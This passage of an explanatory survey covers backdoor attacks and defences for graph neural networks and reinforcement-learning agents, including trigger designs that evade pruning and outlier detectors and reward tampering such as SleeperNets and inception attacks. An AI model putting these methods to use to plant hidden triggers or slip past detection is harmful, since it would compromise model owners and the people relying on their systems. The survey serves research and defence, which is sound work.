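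The attack gets past pruning only if T is about as high as the defender's cut-off, which was roughly 0.2 on PubMed and 0.8 on OGB-arxiv. The attacker can roughly estimate the cut-off from the average similarity of the graph's own edges.

### The right direction but the wrong size

Cosine similarity compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their magnitude. The lists (1, 2) and (50, 100) have a similarity of 1, the highest possible, although the second is 50 times as large. UGBA's penalty therefore allows very large features, and training tends to produce them because a trigger node with large features dominates the average, like the +100 node in the example above.

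Zhang and Dai (2024), in *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, showed how easily a defender can exploit this. They used DOMINANT, an outlier detector that compresses each node's features and connections, then tries to reconstruct them. It learns to reconstruct common kinds of node well, so a large error suggests an unusual node. When they removed the 3% of nodes with the largest errors from PubMed, the success rates of UGBA and GTA fell from 92.3% and 86.6% to zero, and clean accuracy barely changed. The zeros probably overstate the effect slightly. A model usually puts some nodes in the target class even when it sees no trigger, so Zhang and Dai seem to count every removed trigger as a failed attack.

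Random subgraphs with realistic features mostly got past the detector, but even without a detector they succeeded only about 30% of the time. The attacker faces a dilemma because a model learns an unusual trigger more easily than an ordinary one, but an unusual trigger is also easier to detect.

Zhang and Dai's attack, DPGBA (for "distribution preserving graph backdoor attack"), trains the trigger generator against a detector of its own. The detector D gives the probability that a node is real, and the two networks pull the following sum in opposite directions:

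sum of log D(v) over real nodes v + sum of log(1 − D(g)) over trigger nodes g.

The detector raises the sum by distinguishing real nodes from triggers, and the generator lowers it by producing triggers that the detector classifies as real. Real graphs also contain outliers, and a generator could evade the detector by copying them. The detector therefore trains only on typical nodes, which a separate reconstruction test selects beforehand.

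To help the victim's model learn such ordinary triggers, DPGBA adds a second loss term, which rewards triggers that make the surrogate's representations of different targets similar to each other and to those of target-class nodes. DPGBA also weights each training target by exp(−p), where p is the surrogate's probability for the target class after the trigger is added. A target with p = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.41, while one with p = 0.1 gets 0.90, so the generator concentrates on targets on which the attack is still weak.

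On the same four datasets, averaged over the same three architectures, DPGBA succeeded 91.8% to 94.8% of the time with outlier detection and 92.6% to 96.7% without it. Five other outlier detectors did no better when the attacked model was a GCN, where the attack's lowest success rate was 90.9%. These tests allowed more poisoned nodes than Dai and colleagues had used, with 565 on OGB-arxiv instead of 160.

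Such success rates also have a measurement problem, according to *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025). Earlier studies, including the one on DPGBA, attach triggers to many test nodes at once and count how many change label. Since nodes affect each other's predictions, a target may respond to a neighbour's trigger as well as its own, which can push the measured rate up or down. An attacker with a single target would see the effect of only one trigger.

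### Homophily as a limit on triggers

Pruning and outlier detection test different things. The first asks whether a node resembles its neighbours, and the second whether it resembles nodes in general. Pan and Chen (2026), in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, measured the first property directly. They define a node's feature-based homophily as

H(v) = cos(x_v, average of x_u over the neighbours u of v),

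and report its mean for clean nodes and for the trigger nodes of each attack.

| | Clean nodes | GTA triggers | UGBA triggers | DPGBA triggers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 0.18 | −0.12 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| PubMed | 0.26 | −0.05 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Flickr | 0.32 | −0.11 | 0.28 | −0.10 |
| OGB-arxiv | 0.83 | −0.10 | 0.80 | 0.09 |

UGBA's triggers fit their surroundings almost as well as real nodes do, but their size makes them detectable. DPGBA's triggers look like ordinary nodes attached in the wrong place, much as a real paper on databases would look odd among papers on robotics. Each attack passes the test its designers had in mind but does worse on the other.

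An attacker might try to evade both pruning and outlier detection. Zhang and Dai added UGBA's similarity penalty to DPGBA, and this version succeeded 88.6% to 94.7% of the time against pruning. However, the outlier-detection figures they report beside these results are the same as those for DPGBA without the penalty, so the comparison doesn't establish that one set of triggers can pass both tests.

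Pan and Chen argue that no effective attack can blend in completely. To change a prediction, a trigger has to shift the target's internal representation by some amount Δh, and the shift has to point towards the target class. For a small shift, they write this condition as

⟨w_t − w̄, Δh⟩ > 0,

where w_t holds the classifier's weights for the target class and w̄ is the average of all the classes' weights, each counted by its current probability. In the one-number example, a trigger node that scored −1 like everyone else would be invisible, but it would also leave the average at −1. From this condition and their other assumptions, Pan and Chen derive that backdoored nodes must on average have lower feature-based homophily than clean ones.

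A difference in average homophily does not always let a defender pick out individual nodes, though. Features have hundreds of dimensions, so a trigger can match its neighbours in most of them and differ in a few that matter to the classifier. On Cora, even clean nodes have a mean homophily of only 0.18, so a poor match is hard to spot. The difference can also be very small. SPEAR, which alters the target's own features and adds no nodes, left its targets on Flickr with a homophily of 0.310, compared with 0.320 for clean nodes.

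### When the labels have to be correct

In both UGBA and DPGBA, the attacker gives the poisoned nodes a false label. They can't do this if the owner's experts assign the labels or the labels are stored in a protected internal system. In a clean-label attack on a graph, the attacker instead attaches triggers only to training nodes that already belong to the target class.

This is hard on images because the network can recognise a bird without the trigger. It is even harder on graphs, where a node's neighbours often belong to the same class and provide more evidence of that class. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ma and Dai, 2027) adapted the earlier attacks to this setting and tested them on PubMed with 100 poisoned nodes. Random subgraphs succeeded 22.2% of the time, GTA 38.4%, DPGBA 64.2% and UGBA 71.1%. Tripling the number of poisoned nodes raised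 none of these rates by as much as one percentage point, so the attacks were not limited by having too few poisoned nodes.

To find out what the models relied on, the researchers looked at the three most important nodes behind each prediction on a poisoned node in Cora. Trigger nodes made up 12.3% of those nodes for random subgraphs and 42.4% for UGBA, the highest share of the four attacks. The clean neighbours mostly decided the prediction, so training did little to teach the model the trigger.

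They also prove a bound on the chance that the attack works. If a share γ of a node's k most important neighbours are trigger nodes, and γ is below one half, then

P(success) ≤ exp( −k (½ − γ)² · G ),

where G grows with the distance between the two classes as the model represents them. Lowering γ from 0.4 to 0.1 makes the exponent 16 times as large. The bound supports the direction of the argument more than its size. The features are bounded and G can't exceed 2, so with k = 3 the bound never falls below about 22%, even if none of the important neighbours is a trigger node.

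Their attack, BA-Logic, tries to make the trigger the deciding evidence. It first looks for training nodes of the target class that a clean model finds hard to classify, using the score

U(v) = (1 − p_t) − Σ p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the model's probability for class c and p_t the one for the target class. The first part is large when the model doubts the correct label, and the second when it is unsure among all the classes. Turner and colleagues made their images harder to recognise for the same reason. BA-Logic leaves the nodes as they are and selects the ones that are already difficult.

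The second step trains the trigger generator with a measure of importance. For each node j near the target, the attack computes S_j, the size of the gradient of the target-class score with respect to j's features. This is how strongly the score would respond to a small change in that node. Simply maximising S for the trigger nodes would produce enormous gradients and ruin the model, so the attack only asks for a fixed lead T over the clean nodes:

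L_A = max( 0, T − (sum of S over trigger nodes − sum of S over clean nodes) ).

If the trigger nodes' total is 0.6, the clean nodes' total is 1.0 and T is 0.5, the loss is 0.9. It reaches zero once the trigger nodes' total exceeds the clean nodes' total by 0.5. BA-Logic adds this loss and a similarity penalty to a two-level optimisation like UGBA's. The attacker counts on the victim's model learning to rely on the trigger as the surrogate does.

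In tests on Cora, PubMed, Flickr and OGB-arxiv with three victim architectures, BA-Logic succeeded between 94.9% and 100% of the time. No other attack exceeded 72% on any combination of dataset and architecture. The backdoored models' accuracy on clean data was usually within a percentage point of a clean model's. After pruning, the attack still succeeded 96.8% of the time on OGB-arxiv. The researchers also designed defences against their own attack that penalise a model for relying too heavily on particular nodes, and the best of these reduced the success rate to 80.1%.

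Graphs with more links per node needed a larger lead T, because more clean nodes competed with the trigger. GraphSAGE, which uses only a sample of each node's neighbours, was slightly more resistant, probably because the sample sometimes leaves the trigger out. BA-Logic also worked without homophily, succeeding 93.7% to 99.1% of the time on four networks where connected nodes tend to differ.

These results show that the attacker doesn't need false labels, but they still need a good deal of access. They must see the training graph, know which of its nodes have labels, and attach new nodes to labelled members of the target class before training. If that class is "genuine user", the attacker has to connect fake accounts to real people the platform has already checked.

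### Networks with several kinds of node

Many real networks mix different kinds of node, such as the authors, papers and subject fields in a citation database. Pruning links between dissimilar nodes is less reliable in these graphs, because an author and a paper have different kinds of features and may look dissimilar even when the link between them is genuine.

The trigger can also be much smaller. Chen and colleagues propose HGBA, an attack that adds no new nodes. The attacker picks one existing node in advance, and the trigger is a single new edge that connects a target to that node through a particular kind of relation. An ordinary user could create such an edge, and the trigger doesn't depend on the target's features, which may change over time.

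In *HeteroHBA*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found HGBA's fixed trigger unreliable. Across three datasets, three models and three target classes, HGBA's success rate ranged from 0% to 99.6%, and it often varied widely between runs of the same test. Their attack generates a new node for each target and links it to existing nodes that strongly influence predictions of the target class. It also matches the new nodes' features to the statistics of real nodes of the same type. Its success rate was at least 82.7% in every test and often 100%.

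Some of the accuracy figures behind these results are doubtful. For one model on the film dataset, the reported change implies that the backdoor raised accuracy by 24.7 points from a clean accuracy of 79.1%, which would put it above 100%.

A defender in such a network can still compare each node with others of its own type. Gao and colleagues built a defence that splits each type into two clusters and, if the clusters are far enough apart, cuts every link to the smaller cluster. Against this defence, UGBA and DPGBA succeeded less than 20% of the time on two of the three datasets and at most 64% on the third. Gao and colleagues don't report rates for these two attacks without the defence in their main comparison, so the attacks may work poorly on mixed networks even without it. HeteroHBA succeeded at least 81% of the time against the defence, although Gao and colleagues acknowledge that defences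 that perturb the graph's edges can noticeably weaken it.

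## How well do defences for graph neural networks work?

Edge pruning and outlier detection each stopped some attacks, but newer attacks evaded them. A certified defence could end this cycle because it comes with a proof that no change below a stated size can alter a prediction. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the random-subgraph trigger, also tested a certified defence for models that classify whole graphs.

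### A guarantee for very small triggers

One defence adapts an existing technique called randomised subsampling. A graph with n nodes has s = n(n − 1)/2 pairs of nodes. The defender picks z of these pairs at random, keeps any edges connecting them, deletes all other edges and has the GNN classify the resulting graph. The defender repeats this 100 times and takes the majority vote.

Suppose an attacker changes R pairs. A subsample that misses all of them is the same with or without the trigger, so its vote can't change. The chance of such a miss is C(s − R, z) / C(s, z), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Let p be the probability that a subsample of the unaltered graph votes for the winning label. In the worst case, every subsample that contains a changed pair turns against that label, which lowers p by one minus the chance of a miss. The label still wins if more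 than half the votes remain, so the guarantee holds when

C(s − R, z) / C(s, z) > 1.5 − p.

An average Twitter graph has 63 nodes and 1,953 pairs, and the default setting keeps 10% of the pairs, or 196. Each changed pair multiplies the chance that a subsample misses all the changes by about 0.9, so the chance is 0.53 after six changes and 0.48 after seven. Even if every possible subsample gave the same label (p = 1), the right-hand side would be 0.5, so the guarantee would cover at most six changed pairs, enough for a trigger of four nodes. In practice the defender must estimate p from 100 votes. If all 100 agree, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.933, which reduces the guarantee to five pairs, enough for a trigger of three nodes. The default trigger on Twitter is much larger, with 13 nodes and 78 pairs.

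This fits the measurements on Twitter, where every certificate stayed below 10% of the average graph size. Larger graphs would not help, since each changed pair reduces the remaining chance by about a tenth whatever the size of the graph. Keeping only 1% of the pairs would extend the guarantee to about ten nodes, but the GNN would then have to classify a user from some 20 pairs. The guarantee also covers only whether a prediction stays the same, not whether it is correct.

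The vote can still help against triggers too large for the guarantee. With a trigger of 20% of the average graph size, it lowered the attack's success rate on Twitter by 39 percentage points and accuracy by two points. Another comparison in the same study, apparently with the same settings, implies that the success rate dropped by 47 points. With a trigger of 30%, the success rate fell by less than one point. A subsample keeps about eight of the smaller trigger's 78 node pairs and 17 of the larger one's 171, and 17 are evidently enough for the GNN to recognise the larger trigger.

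The defender must also control training. When Zhang and colleagues applied the vote to a GNN that they had not trained on subsamples, its clean accuracy was 48% and the attack succeeded 97% of the time. They also tried to find triggers by searching each graph for its densest part. Even when they gave the search the trigger's size, it found the trigger in only 13% of Bitcoin graphs, 5% of Twitter graphs and 2% of COLLAB graphs.

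### Deleting edges at random

Defences without provable guarantees rely on some trace that a trigger leaves. *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses the change in a model's predictions when edges are deleted. Deleting an edge that joins a trigger to its target usually changes the prediction for the target sharply, while deleting an ordinary edge changes little. A defender could test every edge in turn, but this is slow on dense graphs. It also fails when two edges join the trigger to the target, because deleting either one leaves the trigger connected.

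Their method, RIGBD, deletes edges at random instead. The defender trains a GNN on the suspect graph, backdoor included, then deletes each edge with probability one half and records the new predictions. After K rounds, 20 by default, each node v has the score

s(v) = sum over rounds k of KL(p_v, p_v^k),

where p_v is the prediction on the full graph, p_v^k is the prediction in round k, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A single trigger edge disappears in about ten of the 20 rounds, and two trigger edges disappear together in about five. For this step, the GNN ignores each node's own features. Otherwise they would gain weight whenever neighbours disappeared, and clean nodes would look unstable too.

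The defender then ranks the labelled nodes by score and takes the top node's label as the target class. The defender goes down the list until two nodes in a row have some other label, and treats the nodes above that point as poisoned.

Removing these nodes and retraining would not be enough. DPGBA's triggers resemble the real neighbours of target-class nodes, so even a GNN trained without any poison gave the target label to 34.7% of triggered nodes on Cora, where random guessing would give 14.3%. RIGBD therefore keeps the suspects and trains against their labels by minimising

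sum of log f(v)_t over suspects + ordinary loss over the other labelled nodes,

where f(v)_t is the probability of the target class. To see how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues weakened the detection step until it found only 17.4% of the poisoned nodes on OGB-arxiv. Removing those nodes left the attack with a success rate of about 80%, while training against their labels reduced it to 1.86%.

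At full strength, RIGBD reduced the success rates of the GTA, UGBA and DPGBA attacks from 75–100% to at most 0.34% on six datasets. Clean accuracy was at most 1.1 percentage points lower than with an undefended GCN.

Other researchers could not always reproduce this. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, and Pan, Chen and colleagues both compared their own defences with RIGBD. The table shows the attack success rates that remained under RIGBD.

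| Attack and dataset | Zhang and colleagues | Pan and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UGBA, Cora | 0.01% | 13.2% | 92.5% |
| DPGBA, Flickr | 0.00% | 9.8% | 85.7% |
| GTA, OGB-arxiv | 0.01% | 0.00% | 94.6% |
| UGBA, OGB-arxiv | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Part of the difference on Cora comes from the number of poisoned nodes, which was ten in Yang and colleagues' study and 40 in the other two. In one example, a similar reduction, together with a change to another attack setting, raised UGBA's success rate after RIGBD from 0.44% to 92.44%. But on Flickr and OGB-arxiv, all three studies poisoned the same number of nodes. Yang and colleagues tuned the attacks for strength, and suggest that densely attached triggers survive random deletion. On OGB-arxiv, their version of DPGBA attaches the trigger to each target by three edges, which are all deleted together in only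 one round out of eight. Dense attachment doesn't obviously explain the result for GTA. A defence's success rate evidently depends on how the tester sets up the attack, even when the attack has the same name and budget.

### Cutting the edges that matter most

RIGBD needs the training data. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *E-SAGE*, instead protect a finished model by cleaning the graph around a node just before the model classifies it. They use integrated gradients, a method that measures how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. Every edge gets a weight, which the method raises gradually from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). An edge's importance is

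∫₀¹ ∂F/∂w_e dα,

where F is the model's output, w_e is the weight of edge e, and α is the common value of all the weights as they rise. A trigger has to overturn the evidence from all the other neighbours, so its edge usually has an unusually high score.

If the highest score exceeds a threshold, E-SAGE cuts that edge and computes the scores again. It repeats this because one malicious edge can make others look unimportant. The threshold depends on the number of links d:

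0.45 + 0.35 / (1 + exp(1.2(d − 3.5))).

E-SAGE's threshold for cutting a link is 0.78 for a node with one link and 0.45 for a node with ten. The higher threshold protects poorly connected nodes, for which a single genuine link can matter a great deal. E-SAGE also stops after cutting about a quarter of a node's links. An attacker could in principle exploit this limit, because a node with three genuine links and three trigger links would lose at most two. However, E-SAGE lowered the attack's success rate in a test with two or three UGBA triggers per target.

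E-SAGE reduced GTA's average success rate across three architectures from 95.0% to 4.7% on Cora, from 90.0% to 4.5% on PubMed and from 98.6% to 0.5% on Flickr. For UGBA, which defeats edge pruning, the average fell from 80.1% to 6.1% on Cora, from 93.2% to 6.4% on PubMed and from 97.6% to 0.1% on Flickr. The formula Yuan and colleagues give for the success rate counts all test nodes, including those whose true class is the target class. But they probably left those nodes out, because their success and accuracy figures without a defence never add up to more than 100%.

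On a clean model, the defence lowered accuracy on Cora from 82.9% to 77.7%, but did not lower it on PubMed or Flickr. The defence also slows every prediction. Even with a limit on the number of neighbours it considers, it took 2.4 seconds on OGB-arxiv, apparently for each node.

### Internal links and outside influence

Yang and colleagues looked for a trace that no effective trigger could avoid. Let Δ be the total shift that a trigger causes in the model's output for its target, and split it into

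Δ = E + I.

E is the sum of the shifts that each trigger node would cause alone, and I is the additional shift that the nodes cause in combination. If two nodes would each cause a shift of 1 alone but cause a shift of 5 together, E is 2 and I is 3. A successful attack needs a total shift Δ of at least Θ, so E and I cannot both be smaller than Θ/2. The attacker must therefore concentrate the influence in a few strong nodes, spread it over many that work together, or do both.

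The defender doesn't know the trigger and so can't compute E or I. The defence, called PRAETORIAN, uses two substitutes. To estimate internal correlation, it hides a node's features and has a neural network reconstruct them from the surroundings. The score is

1 / (1 − cos(x, x′))³,

where x holds the real features and x′ the reconstruction. A similarity of 0.5 gives a score of 8, and a similarity of 0.9 gives 1,000. Outlier detection treats a node as suspicious if it is hard to reconstruct. Here a node is suspicious if it is easy to reconstruct once its features are hidden, because triggers tend to repeat patterns that a network can memorise. To estimate external influence, PRAETORIAN hides a node's features from an ordinary classifier and measures how much its neighbours' predictions change.

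The method combines the scores, giving more weight to the one that flags more suspects, and passes them along the edges so that a trigger's score reaches its target. It then ranks the labelled nodes and finds the largest gap between consecutive scores in the top 10%. If at least five nodes above the gap share a label, it treats that label as a target class and searches around those nodes for triggers. It removes the suspected targets and triggers from the clean part of training and, like RIGBD, trains the model not to predict the target label for either.

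The defence cut average attack success from 85.0% to 0.55% across four attacks and four datasets, and the highest remaining rate was 3.7%. Clean accuracy averaged 68.8%, compared with 69.5% for models trained on clean graphs. On graphs without any attack, the defence flagged an average of about three nodes or fewer and lowered accuracy by at most 0.22 points. In the same attack tests, attacks succeeded on average 55.4% of the time against RIGBD, 53.2% against outlier detection and 62.3% against edge pruning. Outlier detection and edge pruning could do better than these figures suggest, because Yang and colleagues applied them only during training, and both can also clean the graph at prediction time.

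The two scores detect different attacks. With the internal score alone, GTA succeeded 96.0% of the time on OGB-arxiv, and with the external score alone, DPGBA succeeded 92.7% of the time.

The proof offers less protection than it seems to, because it concerns external influence (E) and internal correlation (I), while the defender measures scores that stand in for them. The internal score measures how predictable a node's features are, not how strongly trigger nodes reinforce each other's effect on a target. In 40 test runs on Cora and PubMed, the rank correlation between each score and the true quantity was 0.66 for external influence and 0.61 for internal correlation. A trigger could therefore have a large influence and still get ordinary scores.

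### Nodes that do not fit their surroundings

The RIGBD defence depends on an edge between the trigger and the target node. The SPEAR attack adds no such edge because it changes only the target's own features. In tests by Pan and colleagues on Cora, PubMed, Flickr and OGB-arxiv, SPEAR succeeded against RIGBD between 62% and 99.99% of the time. Deleting edges around a poisoned node changed the model's prediction for it no more than it would for a clean node.

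Their alternative, CoGBD, relies on their finding that both kinds of attack lower feature-based homophily, the similarity between a node's features and those of its neighbours. A network learns to reconstruct each node's features x and its neighbours' combined features m from the graph. Each node then gets the error

e = ‖x − x′‖² + α‖m − m′‖² + β‖x − m′‖²,

where x′ and m′ are the reconstructions and α and β are weights. The last term is large when a node differs from what its neighbourhood would suggest. On OGB-arxiv, leaving it out raised DPGBA's success after the defence from 0.06% to 79.3%.

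CoGBD treats the 3% of nodes with the largest errors as suspicious. If a suspect has no label, it is probably a trigger node, and the defender cuts its edges. If it has a label, it is probably a poisoned target, and the defender trains against that label. Many suspects must be innocent. On OGB-arxiv, 3% of the training graph is about 4,000 nodes, while SPEAR poisons 565, so at most one suspect in seven is really poisoned. To limit the damage, the training gives each node a weight that depends on its error. (The formula for this weight has a minus sign that would make the most normal nodes the most suspicious, presumably a misprint.)

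CoGBD reduced the success rates of GTA, UGBA, DPGBA and SPEAR from at least 92.7% to at most 2.9% on the four datasets, except for SPEAR on PubMed, which still succeeded 7.3% of the time. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point under attack and by at most 0.84 points on clean graphs. CoGBD found all of SPEAR's targets on Flickr, even though their average homophily is almost the same as that of clean nodes. The full reconstruction error therefore seems to detect more than a difference in average similarity.

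Pan and colleagues' proof that effective attacks must lower homophily assumes much of what it concludes. For triggers made of new nodes, it assumes that they make the neighbourhood less similar to the target by some fixed margin. For feature triggers, it assumes that moving a node towards the target class moves it away from its neighbours. The second assumption is plausible when the attacker relabels a node from another class, but much less so in a clean-label attack such as BA-Logic, where the poisoned training nodes and many of their neighbours already belong to the target class.

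### Attackers who know the defence

UGBA and DPGBA got past earlier defences because their designers knew what those defences measured. A fair test of a new defence therefore needs an attacker who knows what it measures. Of the defences without a proof, only PRAETORIAN comes with a broad set of such tests. The table shows some of those tests.

| Attack | Success without defence | Success with PRAETORIAN | Trigger nodes found |
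| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPGBA trained against the full defence | 98.1% | 0.0% | 86% |
| UGBA, two or more target classes | 96.0% | 2.2% | 93% |
| UGBA, one trigger node, correct labels | 92.2% | 6.8% | 84% |
| DPGBA, one trigger node, correct labels | 53.7% | 18.1% | 26% |

In the first test, the attacker ran the defence repeatedly and kept the triggers that worked best against it. The initial detection missed two of the three nodes in each trigger, but the third led the defence to them. The attack was also conspicuous because it lowered the undefended model's clean accuracy to 71.6%.

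PRAETORIAN missed about three quarters of the triggers in the last row. Each trigger is a single node, so it has no other trigger nodes to correlate with, and if its target already belongs to the target class, removing the trigger hardly changes the prediction. However, this attack had a lower success rate from the start. When the attacker poisoned 40 nodes instead of ten to strengthen it, PRAETORIAN found 60% of the triggers and the success rate fell to 0.4%.

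Yang and colleagues conclude that the attacker must choose between weak triggers that escape detection and strong triggers that the defender will notice. The evidence that the defender will notice strong triggers is mixed. In one test, they added heavy random noise to the trigger nodes' features, which made them hard to reconstruct, and spread the attack over large triggers and many targets. Some of these attacks on Cora still succeeded more than 80% of the time after the defence, in certain cases with little loss of clean accuracy. The researchers argue that so many noisy nodes would be conspicuous, and they are probably right, because the largest setting they tried would add 16,000 trigger nodes to a network of 2,708 papers. But PRAETORIAN did not stop these attacks, so their conclusion holds only if the defender also runs another check, such as a limit on sudden growth around a node. The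 researchers suggest such checks but did not test them.

The defence also ignores any label with fewer than five suspects. Yang and colleagues reason that a model needs repeated examples to learn a backdoor, but the smallest attack they report poisons ten nodes. When they raised the minimum to 11 suspects on Cora, the average attack success rate after the defence rose to 46%, so the defence would do little to stop an attack that worked with four poisoned nodes. They had no public code for attacks designed from the start to use correct labels, so they adapted UGBA and DPGBA instead. They did not test triggers made only of features.

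The other defences have had easier tests. Zhang and colleagues tried RIGBD against triggers with two connecting edges, but not against an attacker who trains triggers to survive random deletion. Yuan and colleagues did not test E-SAGE against triggers designed to evade explanation methods, leaving that to future work. BA-Logic instead makes its triggers as important as possible to the prediction, which should make them easier for E-SAGE to detect, but the E-SAGE experiments predate BA-Logic. An obvious attack on CoGBD would add the reconstruction error to the trigger generator's loss, much as UGBA added cosine similarity and DPGBA added an outlier detector, but Pan and colleagues do not report a test of this kind.

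## How is a backdoor planted in an agent that learns from reward?

An attacker who poisons a graph dataset can usually relabel the examples. A reinforcement learning agent learns only from rewards, so to make it take a particular action (the target action) whenever a trigger appears, the attacker has to ensure that the agent is rewarded for that action.

This is harder than changing a label, because the agent judges an action by everything that follows it. It compares actions by their values,

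Q(s, a) = r + γV(s′),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation that the action leads to, and V(s′) is the discounted total of the rewards the agent can expect from there. The attacker may be able to alter r on a few steps, but V(s′) depends on the rest of the episode. If the target action steers a car off the road, V(s′) is low, and the agent will learn that too.

For these agents, the attack success rate is the share of triggered observations on which the agent takes the target action. The return, the total reward over a clean episode, replaces clean accuracy.

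### Patches on Atari screens

Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, planted backdoors in agents that play six Atari games from screen pixels. Their trigger was a 3 × 3 pixel patch in the upper left corner. On a small share of training steps, the attacker added the patch, then set the reward to +1 if the agent took the target action and to −1 if it took any other. In a two-player game, the opponent's moves can also serve as a trigger.

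The −1 matters as much as the +1 because these agents learn from an action's advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better the action is than what the agent usually does in the same situation. If every step with the patch brought a reward, the agent would learn to expect a reward whenever the patch appeared, but no action would seem better than the others.

Kiourti and colleagues considered two attackers. The weaker one controls only the environment, so it can change observations and rewards but must wait for the agent to try the target action on its own. The stronger one, such as a company that trains agents for customers, can also overwrite the agent's actions. It makes the agent take the target action on half of the poisoned steps and some other action on the rest.

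Altering 20,000 of 80 million training steps (0.025%) was enough to plant the backdoor. With the patch on screen, the agents took the target action 99% to 100% of the time, and without it they played about as well as ordinary agents. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle. With the patch, the stronger attacker's agent lost a life after 24 steps on average, and the weaker attacker's agent after 26. An ordinary agent lasted 723 steps with the same patch. The ball takes roughly 20 steps to return to the paddle, so the backdoored agents were missing it almost immediately. A third version of the attack, which rewarded random actions, was just as destructive but needed more poisoned steps.

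### Why a fixed reward can fail

Take an agent with a discount factor of 0.99. On a triggered screen, the target action earns +1 and leads to a future worth V₁, while the best alternative earns −1 and leads to a future worth V₂. The agent learns to take the target action only if

1 + 0.99V₁ > −1 + 0.99V₂,

which means that V₂ − V₁ must be less than 2/0.99, or about 2.02. Suppose the target action leads to a future worth 5 and the alternative to one worth 10. The target action is then worth 1 + 4.95 = 5.95 and the alternative −1 + 9.9 = 8.9, so the agent learns to ignore the trigger. A gap of 5 is not unusual, since an agent that earns one point per step indefinitely has a future worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

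TrojDRL probably worked on Atari because the patch appeared on isolated steps during training. One wrong move rarely loses the ball, so the difference in future value between a wrong move and the right one stayed small. The wrong moves added up and did damage later, when the patch stayed on screen.

*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) uses two small constructed tasks to show that increasing the attacker's rewards, +c and −c, does not always help. In one, the return from refusing the target action grows with c, so no value of c is large enough. In the other, the agent can reach its goal by a fast or a slow route. The trigger appears at random on the way, and each appearance is a chance to earn c, so the agent learns to take the slow route. If c is 40 and the trigger appears on 0.5% of steps, each extra step is worth 0.2 points on average. The attack then worsens the agent's behaviour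 even when the trigger is absent, and the owner may notice.

(Kiourti and colleagues present TrojDRL as the first attack of its kind on such agents. Rathbun and colleagues call it only "one of the first", and cite a study of backdoors in agents with memory that appeared a month earlier, in February 2019.)

### Rewards that cancel the future

SleeperNets adjusts the reward to each situation. On a triggered step, the reward becomes

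r = 1 − γV(s′) for the target action, and r = 0 − γV(s′) for any other.

When the agent adds the discounted future value γV(s′) to this reward, it cancels the same amount subtracted within the reward. In the example above, the target action's reward is 1 − 4.95 = −3.95 and the alternative's is 0 − 9.9 = −9.9. Adding the future value back brings the totals to 1 and 0, so the agent prefers the target action however bad its consequences are.

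The attack makes a second correction to protect the agent's normal behaviour. The step before a triggered one would otherwise inherit the triggered step's artificial value, so the attack subtracts that value from the earlier step's reward and adds the value the situation would have had without the trigger. The agent then gains nothing by seeking out or avoiding triggers.

The attacker needs V(s′) for this, but can't know it while the episode is running. With SleeperNets, the attacker therefore waits until the episode ends, estimates V(s′) from the rewards the agent collected after reaching s′, and edits the record before the agent learns from it. With TrojDRL, the attacker has to decide at every step without knowing what comes next. Both attacks require the same access, which in practice means breaking into the machine where the agent trains.

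Rathbun and colleagues prove that, in the altered task, a policy is optimal on triggered observations exactly when it always takes the target action there, and optimal on clean observations exactly when it is optimal there in the original task. The proofs assume that the trigger never occurs naturally and that the attacker knows the true values. The results describe optimal policies, which real training only approximates.

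The experiments suggest that the approximation is good enough. The table shows attack success rates averaged over three training runs. The BadRL attack places triggers where the target action would do the most harm. In these experiments, the TrojDRL agents were free to choose their own actions, and BadRL used a hand-made trigger instead of the optimised one in its original design.

| Task | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | BadRL |
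| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merging on a highway | 100% | 57.2% | 0.2% |
| Driving with safety limits | 100% | 86.7% | 70.6% |
| Trading Bitcoin | 100% | 97.5% | 38.8% |
| Car racing | 100% | 73.0% | 44.1% |
| Breakout | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Q*bert | 100% | 98.4% | 47.2% |

TrojDRL's fixed rewards worked well on the two Atari games and much worse on three of the other tasks, as expected from the argument about future value. SleeperNets kept at least 96.5% of an unpoisoned agent's return on every task, while TrojDRL kept only 26.6% on car racing. SleeperNets also stopped poisoning whenever its success rate reached 100%, so it altered 0.001% of the steps on Breakout.

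The attack's weakness is the size of the rewards it needs. Cancelling out future rewards worth 100 takes a reward of about −99, which is conspicuous in a game where rewards lie between 0 and 1.

### Staying within normal rewards

Many training programs clip rewards to a fixed range or rescale them, which would erase an attacker's out-of-range rewards even if nobody were looking for an attack. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) reports that TrojDRL and SleeperNets produced rewards from −5 to +6 on Q*bert, although the game's own rewards lie between 0 and 1. A one-line check for values outside the game's range would catch both attacks with no false alarms.

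With rewards limited to that range, neither attack can work on every task. Rathbun and colleagues give the example of an agent that chooses once, at the start, between an action that ends the episode with no reward and one that leads to a reward of 1 on every later step, which is worth 99 at a discount factor of 0.99. If the attacker's target is the action that ends the episode, the attacker can offer a reward of at most 1 for it. Forcing the agent to take that action during training, as the stronger version of TrojDRL does, only gives the agent more evidence that the action is bad.

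The "inception" attack changes the agent's record of what it did. After an episode, the attacker looks for steps where the agent chose well, adds the trigger to the stored observation and replaces the stored action with the target action. In the example, the agent chose the good action and then collected 99, but the altered record shows that it saw the trigger, took the target action and collected 99. Every later reward in the record is genuine, so none is out of range. In this way, a driving agent that went straight and did well can learn that turning right leads to high rewards when the trigger is visible.

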